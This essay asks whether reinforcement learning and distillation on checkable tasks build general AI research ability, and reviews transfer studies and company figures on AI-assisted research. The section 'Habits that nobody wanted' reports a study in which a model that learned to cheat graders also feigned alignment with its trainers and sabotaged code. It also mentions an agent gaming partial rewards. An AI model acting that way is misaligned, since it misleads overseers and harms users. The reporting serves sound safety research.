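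All the researchers work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, and the 363 tasks are its own. Its business benefits from a finding that a few hundred such tasks improve work they do not cover. The papers state most of these limits, but the result needs independent replication, preferably with a second model trained for the same cost on software tasks.

### Coding practice and longer coding tasks

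Surge AI followed this in October 2026 with a study limited to programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-weight model, on 1,700 of the company's coding tasks, using each task about once and no imitation stage. The reward was the share of new requirements met, but it dropped to zero if the agent failed even one test of what had worked before.

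This time there are confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
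| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but all the gains are positive. Pooling the five independent sets of tasks gives a gain of 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11. Two of the starting scores come from other organisations' tests of the same model. On DeepSWE, Surge AI's own test of the untrained model gave 26.5% instead of 31.0%. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

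All six benchmarks test programming and command-line work, so these gains are within one domain. They do extend to longer tasks and unfamiliar scaffolds. SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems and take hours, longer than anything in the training. On both SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent worked in a scaffold it had never used, which is some evidence that the model learned more than its training interface.

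Here too, the skills that transferred seem to involve finishing a job carefully. On DeepSWE, the untrained model's typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case it met almost all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. On another task, the trained model had to write a decompression program with no reference program to check it against. It first wrote a matching compressor so it could check that compressed files came back intact. These examples also come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved.

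An earlier paper, *SWE-RL* (2025), claims broader transfer, from programming to other subjects. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues trained a Llama model on records of real software changes, rewarding edits that resembled the developers' own. They reported gains on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding, though three of the five still involve code. A model trained by imitation got worse on average. The SWE-RL model wrote its edits directly, without running commands or tests, so the results provide little evidence about the skills of a working agent.

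### Habits that nobody wanted

Bad habits can also spread from one kind of work to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat automatic graders, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks whose graders had such weaknesses. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave where there was no grader to fool. It feigned agreement with its trainers' aims, cooperated with users who had harmful goals and tried to sabotage code. Safety training on chat-style prompts repaired its behaviour in conversation but not in agent tasks. When the researchers stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour. The tricks work only on particular graders, so what spread was evidently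 something closer to a general attitude towards rules. The researchers made cheating more likely on purpose, so the study does not show how often this happens by accident. Agents can learn to exploit rewards by accident, though. Mehta and colleagues first rewarded their office agent for separate stretches of a task, and had to stop because it learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing.

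### Ways of working against knowledge

Ways of working seem to transfer further than knowledge, at least in the experiments that allow a comparison. Du and colleagues' five models gained an average of about 8 points on ALFWorld, which rewards planning and persistence, but only 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions depend heavily on knowledge. Qwen repaired more software repositories after training on office tasks, which cannot have taught it a repository's conventions. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more reliably apply what it already knew.

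The comparison is biased toward ways of working, though. A fact about one company's budget is useless in a code repository, while the habit of checking is useful almost anywhere, so the habit would transfer better even if the model learned both equally well. Habits also do not transfer easily in absolute terms. Xi and colleagues' agents gained twelve times as much in their own environment as elsewhere, and the software agents that learned from their own logs improved far less on new tasks than on the logged ones.

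It is also unclear whether these are new skills. The original Qwen model already ran tests in more than a third of its software repairs, so the training may only have made it do so more often. A simple experiment could help settle this by adding a few sentences to the original model's prompt, telling it to list the requirements, run the tests and look for other code that depends on its changes. If that recovers most of the 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the scaffold could have supplied the improvement without any training. If it recovers little, the trained model has probably learned when and how to check, which is harder to write into a prompt.

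## Whether distillation adds up to general research ability

Training on office work made a model more likely to run tests when it repaired software, and careful checking is part of research. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth testing and when the evidence is good enough, and no program can score those decisions. The hope that training on solutions found by search will still produce a good researcher depends on five premises.

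1. Scaffolds find solutions that the model alone does not.
2. Training puts that ability into the model's weights.
3. The gain reaches tasks that were absent from the training.
4. Research tasks are close enough to the trained ones to share in the gain.
5. The gain is large enough to matter for research.

If they all hold, repeated search and training on checkable problems would also make the model better at research, including research on how to train models.

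### What the experiments already grant

Scaffolds can find solutions that a model rarely or never finds alone, as the tree search did on the Game of 24 and the simple loop did on circle packing. In both cases a program could check the final answer.

Training moves part of this ability into the weights. In Gai and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, students the same size as the original model kept about 40% of the gain from a tree of 85 calls.

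Training on one kind of task also improves performance on other kinds, but by much less. Xi and colleagues' agents gained a twelfth as much in other environments as in the ones they were trained in. Surge AI's model, which was trained on office tasks, gained about a third as many points on software repairs as on held-out office tasks.

The losses from distillation and transfer compound. If a student keeps 40% of a scaffold's gain, and between a twelfth and a third of that carries over to a new field, 3% to 13% of the original gain remains. These figures come from different models and tests, so the calculation only shows how quickly the gain can shrink. Repeating the loop of search and distillation could increase the gain, as long as each round of search still finds something new.

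### A competition problem and a research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two real research projects rather than competition problems. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their central questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, GPUs, web access and $3,000 in credit for model calls to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who supplied the question graded the result.

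| | Competition problem | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The organisers, who know that it has an answer | The researcher, who may find that it has none |
| Time until feedback | Seconds after the answer | Days or months |
| Checker | A program compares the answer or runs tests | Experts judge, and they often disagree |
| When the work is finished | When there is an answer | When the researcher thinks the evidence is good enough |
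| Attempts a trainer can afford | Tens of thousands | A few |

Even these projects leave out part of research, because the authors supplied the questions and had already found them worth months of work.

Expert reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Training on such decisions would often reward a model for the wrong paper.

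The premise that research resembles the training tasks is easier to defend for some parts of research than for the whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI to sort the work its researchers give coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating. Building and running give quick feedback, because code works or crashes and a training run improves a score or doesn't. These phases look much like the programming and command-line tasks that developers already train on. Deciding what to work on bears little resemblance to those tasks, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August 2026, although use of the agents had grown in every phase since January.

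### Training with a learned judge

A reward model might replace the missing checker. It is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it can score an answer without being given the correct one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a reward model to training with a checker, and measures how far each carries over to the tasks the other is used for.

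They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. Some copies got competition mathematics problems, and some got web questions with known answers on many subjects, mostly science and engineering. Others got open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. On mathematics, a program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On web questions, a small language model compared the final answer with the known one. A reward model with eight billion weights could score answers to any prompt. All copies trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares each attempt with a second network's prediction rather than a group's average.

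Tests of mathematics and code have right answers. To measure open-ended ability, the study used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, which AlpacaEval corrects for reply length. The table shows the main results.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
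|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
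| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training did slightly better on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Mathematics training with a checker also improved chat scores. It gained 38 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 53 for chat training, but only 26 on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.

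Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were competition problems, but 12.7 when they were web questions, which leave more room for explanations to vary in quality. Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 230,000 questions with known answers, scored about the same on both open-ended tests as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

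Yin and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric. Gains on checkable tasks hardly depend on the prompts or the reward, while open-ended gains need a reward model and grow with the share of open-ended prompts. They found the same order with Qwen3-8B-Base, where Arena-Hard rose from 45.6% to 69.0% after training on mathematics with a checker and to 85.1% after training on chat. Two smaller reward models gave much the same result. Imitation again did badly, with a copy trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations falling to 46.2% on MATH500 and 12.6% on Arena-Hard.

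The result is encouraging for the argument about research because training can evidently be useful without a checker. But a developer who trains only on questions with checkable answers gets some of the quality on open-ended tasks, and adding more questions doesn't improve it further.

### How much of this is transfer

Much of the large gain in open-ended replies after training on mathematics may come from learning to finish an answer. The base model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% for the copy trained on mathematics with a checker. A reply cut off at the limit will usually lose a comparison, even if its content is good.

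Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0% to 27.2% and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. Training on chat with the reward model raised them to 45.9% and 35.1%. Chat training also raised MATH500 from 43.6% to 47.2%, left the code test MBPP unchanged and lowered AIME from 2.8% to 2.5%. Yin and colleagues describe these results as following the Qwen pattern, and the runs do rank in the same order. But transfer between the two kinds of task shrank to a few points in both directions, which suggests that the large effects in Qwen depended on starting from a model without instruction training.

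Qwen's code scores also depend partly on response format. After one pass over the mathematics problems, the copy's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3%, but by the fifth pass it was 81.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute these early swings to how quickly each copy learns the response format. When they converted line breaks that the larger Qwen model had written as literal characters into actual line breaks, its MBPP score before training rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

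The mathematics gains look sounder. Answers with correct reasoning and bad formatting made up only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 results, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. That count includes outputs that collapse into repetition, so here too some of the improvement may come from finishing more answers. Within 32 attempts, the base model solved 33.3% of 90 AIME problems, against 38.9% after mathematics training and 36.7% after chat training. On the 2026 exam alone, the one least likely to be in the pretraining data, the base model solved 11 of 30 problems, the mathematics-trained model nine and the chat-trained model eight. These counts are too small to show a loss, but they give no sign that training increased the number of problems the model could solve.

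The speed of the gains also suggests that training brought out what the model already knew. After fifteen updates on about 1,000 chat prompts, the model had already reached 76.4% on MATH500 and its full gain on HumanEval. So few updates on chat prompts cannot have taught it much mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8% with about 1,000 prompts to 61.2% with 5,000, though larger sets also meant more training steps.

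The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics with a checker and then on chat gave the highest MATH500 score of these runs, 83.2%, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but its 48.8% on AlpacaEval was well below the score from training on chat alone. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

A language model judges the open-ended tests, and its preferences affect the scores. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three runs they checked ranked in the same order, but chat training's lead over mathematics training on Arena-Hard fell from 15.2 points to 7.7.

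The largest gap between the study and the argument about research is that none of the tests required tools or a long project. A person can often say within a minute which of two chat replies is better, so it is feasible to collect enough choices to train a reward model. Each run described here used about 61,000 scored answers and took roughly three hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The same number of research projects at Kirgis and colleagues' budget would cost up to $184 million in model calls alone, and an expert would need several days to grade each one.

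### Agents on unpublished questions

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. They handled all of the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled finished papers. People patched a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the results were in, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

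Both papers failed: on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"), the original authors gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tabular data a 1. The tabular agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. The persona paper's grader found the choice of experiments bizarre. But the literature reviews impressed both graders, who also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

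The agents' judgement failed mostly after those first ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests with little data, and didn't fundamentally change course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

The agents also got plenty of criticism and used it poorly. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but gave minor ones equal weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues call this a gap between generating and verifying, and note that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. That would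 answer much of the objection that research has no checker.

It is too early to say whether the reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another automatic reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An agent trained against such a lenient reviewer would presumably learn to get its approval.

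Agent training has already reduced some of these kinds of failure elsewhere. The papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the agents ignored instructions about how long to explore. Both are failures to follow requirements, and Surge AI's model became better at following those of office tasks. There is no comparable evidence that training helps agents decide that a result is too weak to publish or that a whole approach is wrong.

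The study covers only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions in a different scaffold, reproduced nearly all of the failures, so the scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

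Agents do far better at research when their attempts can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects from 2026. In one, agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. In another, on AI alignment, parallel agents searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and its developers report that the agents beat a limited human baseline. In both projects, a program could score every attempt by how well the trained model performed. So the premise that research resembles the training tasks seems true for research that people have already given a numerical score, and mostly unproven for the rest.

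How much that restriction matters depends on how AI progress happens. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work needs open-ended research and how much consists of steadily improving well-specified scores.

### What AI already adds to research

The available measurements come from the AI companies or depend on their data. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

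By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio had passed one to one only in June. The coding agents' success rates, as rated by another AI agent, generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The ratings cover only tasks whose outcome the rating agent could establish, so they favour tasks that can be checked. Researchers also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown significantly.

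Anthropic rates its own research and development on a six-step scale, also from Epoch AI. Raj gives the definitions in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, the AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy. Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

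No measured area had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this level would require the AI to identify the problem itself as well as solve it. That is close to general research ability. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

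The most independent figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If the contributions are additive, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

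METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. We would expect faster progress on such tasks even if nothing transferred to open-ended ones. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in detail.

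A doubling of pace is large enough to matter for research by any standard. It is also possible without general research ability, as a standard formula shows. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If building, running and writing take 80% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if those parts took no time, the project would go only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. These figures assume that steps follow one another and that nothing else, such as compute, runs short. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a summary of METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important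 contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could increase further by default. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement.

### Why these figures do not show transfer

A model that helps with research may have learned to do so from mathematics and coding exercises, or it may have trained on research work directly. The company figures are consistent with either explanation. OpenAI does not say which tasks its agents trained on, and AI companies rarely do.

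Training agents directly on research tasks would be easy to arrange. Kirgis and colleagues describe several automatically scored benchmarks in which agents reproduce published studies, enter machine-learning competitions or improve a small language model, and any such task can be used for training as well as testing. A company could also train on the logs of its own agents, which work on its code every day. The software agent that learned from its own logs improved far more on the logged tasks than on others, so training on a company's own research could produce impressive results there with hardly any transfer.

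Between February and August, both companies will also have had new models, better scaffolds and staff with more practice at delegating. Distilled search is one of several possible contributors, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, because it depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI really automates.

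Whether a skill came from transfer or from direct training may not matter to a company that wants faster progress, but it matters for judging general research ability, because direct training only works for research that someone has already turned into a scored task. An AI that could design and build its own successor would also have to handle questions that nobody has turned into scored tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a system as where the trend leads if it continues far enough, and says the company has not reached that point.

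### An environment for every skill, or broad skill from many

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every problem they can find or invent. He also suspected that developers take ideas for training environments from the benchmarks, which would explain why models score so well but still make elementary mistakes in ordinary use.

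If he is right, each new skill needs its own environment, and the fifth premise fails because the gain that reaches research is too small. The controlled experiments fit this view fairly well. Xi and colleagues' agents gained little outside their own environment, and training in general hardly helped the models with unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, took the opposite position in 2025. It compared reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. Pretraining on a wide range of text then produced a model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects the same from reinforcement learning once developers train across thousands of varied environments instead of a few. One way it proposed to create environments is to have models rebuild existing software,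 because each copy can be checked against the original program.

The best argument that distillation could still add up to general research ability is that nearly all the experiments that suggest otherwise train on one domain or a handful, which makes them a poor test of broad training. Breadth does seem to help, since training on 400 generated environments and training on 13,000 small tool-use environments both raised scores on outside tests.

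A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the gains are only a few points, after more practice than any person would need. Every environment also relies on a program that can check the answer, and adding variety doesn't remove that limitation. A new research result can't be checked the way a rebuilt program can, because there is no original to compare it with. Pretraining had an advantage here, since its text contained arguments, failed ideas and criticism on every subject, whether or not anyone could check them.

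Defenders of breadth can answer that comparing models with people is unfair, because an adult who learns to program in 100 hours brings years of varied experience and whatever evolution supplied. On evolution, Sutskever observed that people also learn quickly and reliably in mathematics and programming, which it can't have prepared them for, so he thinks they have a better way of learning. His argument doesn't account for the years of experience, and nobody knows how much varied practice a model would need to match them.

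Both sides have money at stake, since Mechanize sells environments and Sutskever's company is betting on a different approach to training. Researchers could narrow the disagreement fairly simply by training copies of one model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments with the same total compute, then testing them all on kinds of task that none of the environments covers. If the gain keeps growing with each step, Mechanize's expectation becomes much more plausible. If it flattens after a few hundred, more environments of the same sort will not produce a researcher. We can't combine the results with 400 and with 13,000 environments into such a curve, because they came from different models, training and tests.

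### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would compare a model trained on search-found solutions with one that wasn't, using the same research tasks and scaffold. No published study seems to have done this. Kirgis and colleagues had suitable research tasks but didn't compare training methods. Yin and colleagues did compare them, but tested only single replies. The office-to-software study is perhaps the closest for long tasks because it kept repositories out of training, but tests still determine whether a repair works.

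The experiment would need an open model with published training data, so that anyone can see how much research-like material it contains. Researchers would run a scaffold around the model in domains such as mathematics, programming exercises and games, keep the solutions that pass a check, and make four versions of it.

| Version | Training | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | The starting point |
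| Search-trained | Solutions found by the scaffold | The effect the argument predicts |
| Sample-trained | The same number of solutions from plain sampling | What search adds to ordinary practice |
| Research-trained | Research tasks with automatic scores | How much direct training would have gained |

All four would then work on the central questions of unpublished papers, in one scaffold with the same time and budget. The papers' authors would grade the results without knowing which version produced each one. Hiding the version is easier than hiding that an AI was involved, and it removes the bias that matters for the comparison, which is graders favoring one version over another.

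Two questions would be too few. If the difference between two versions' grades on the same question has a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale, about 32 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of half a point. Testing four versions would then require 128 papers, which would cost up to $384,000 in model calls at Kirgis and colleagues' budget, plus graphics processors and a great deal of the authors' time.

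A small open model might do so badly on every project that all its papers got the lowest grade, so the experiment could not measure transfer. Graders could avoid this by also scoring intermediate decisions, such as whether the agent chose a sensible hypothesis, tested it with enough data and gave up a dead end in time. These scores would also show which skills had improved. If the search-trained version wrote better code but abandoned good ideas just as early as the untrained one, training would have improved its engineering but not its research judgement.

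The AI companies could run a cheaper version with models they already have. They keep copies of a model from different points in its training and know which research tasks the later training included. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. Those evaluators could give the same unpublished questions to the copies saved just before and just after a round of training that included no research tasks.
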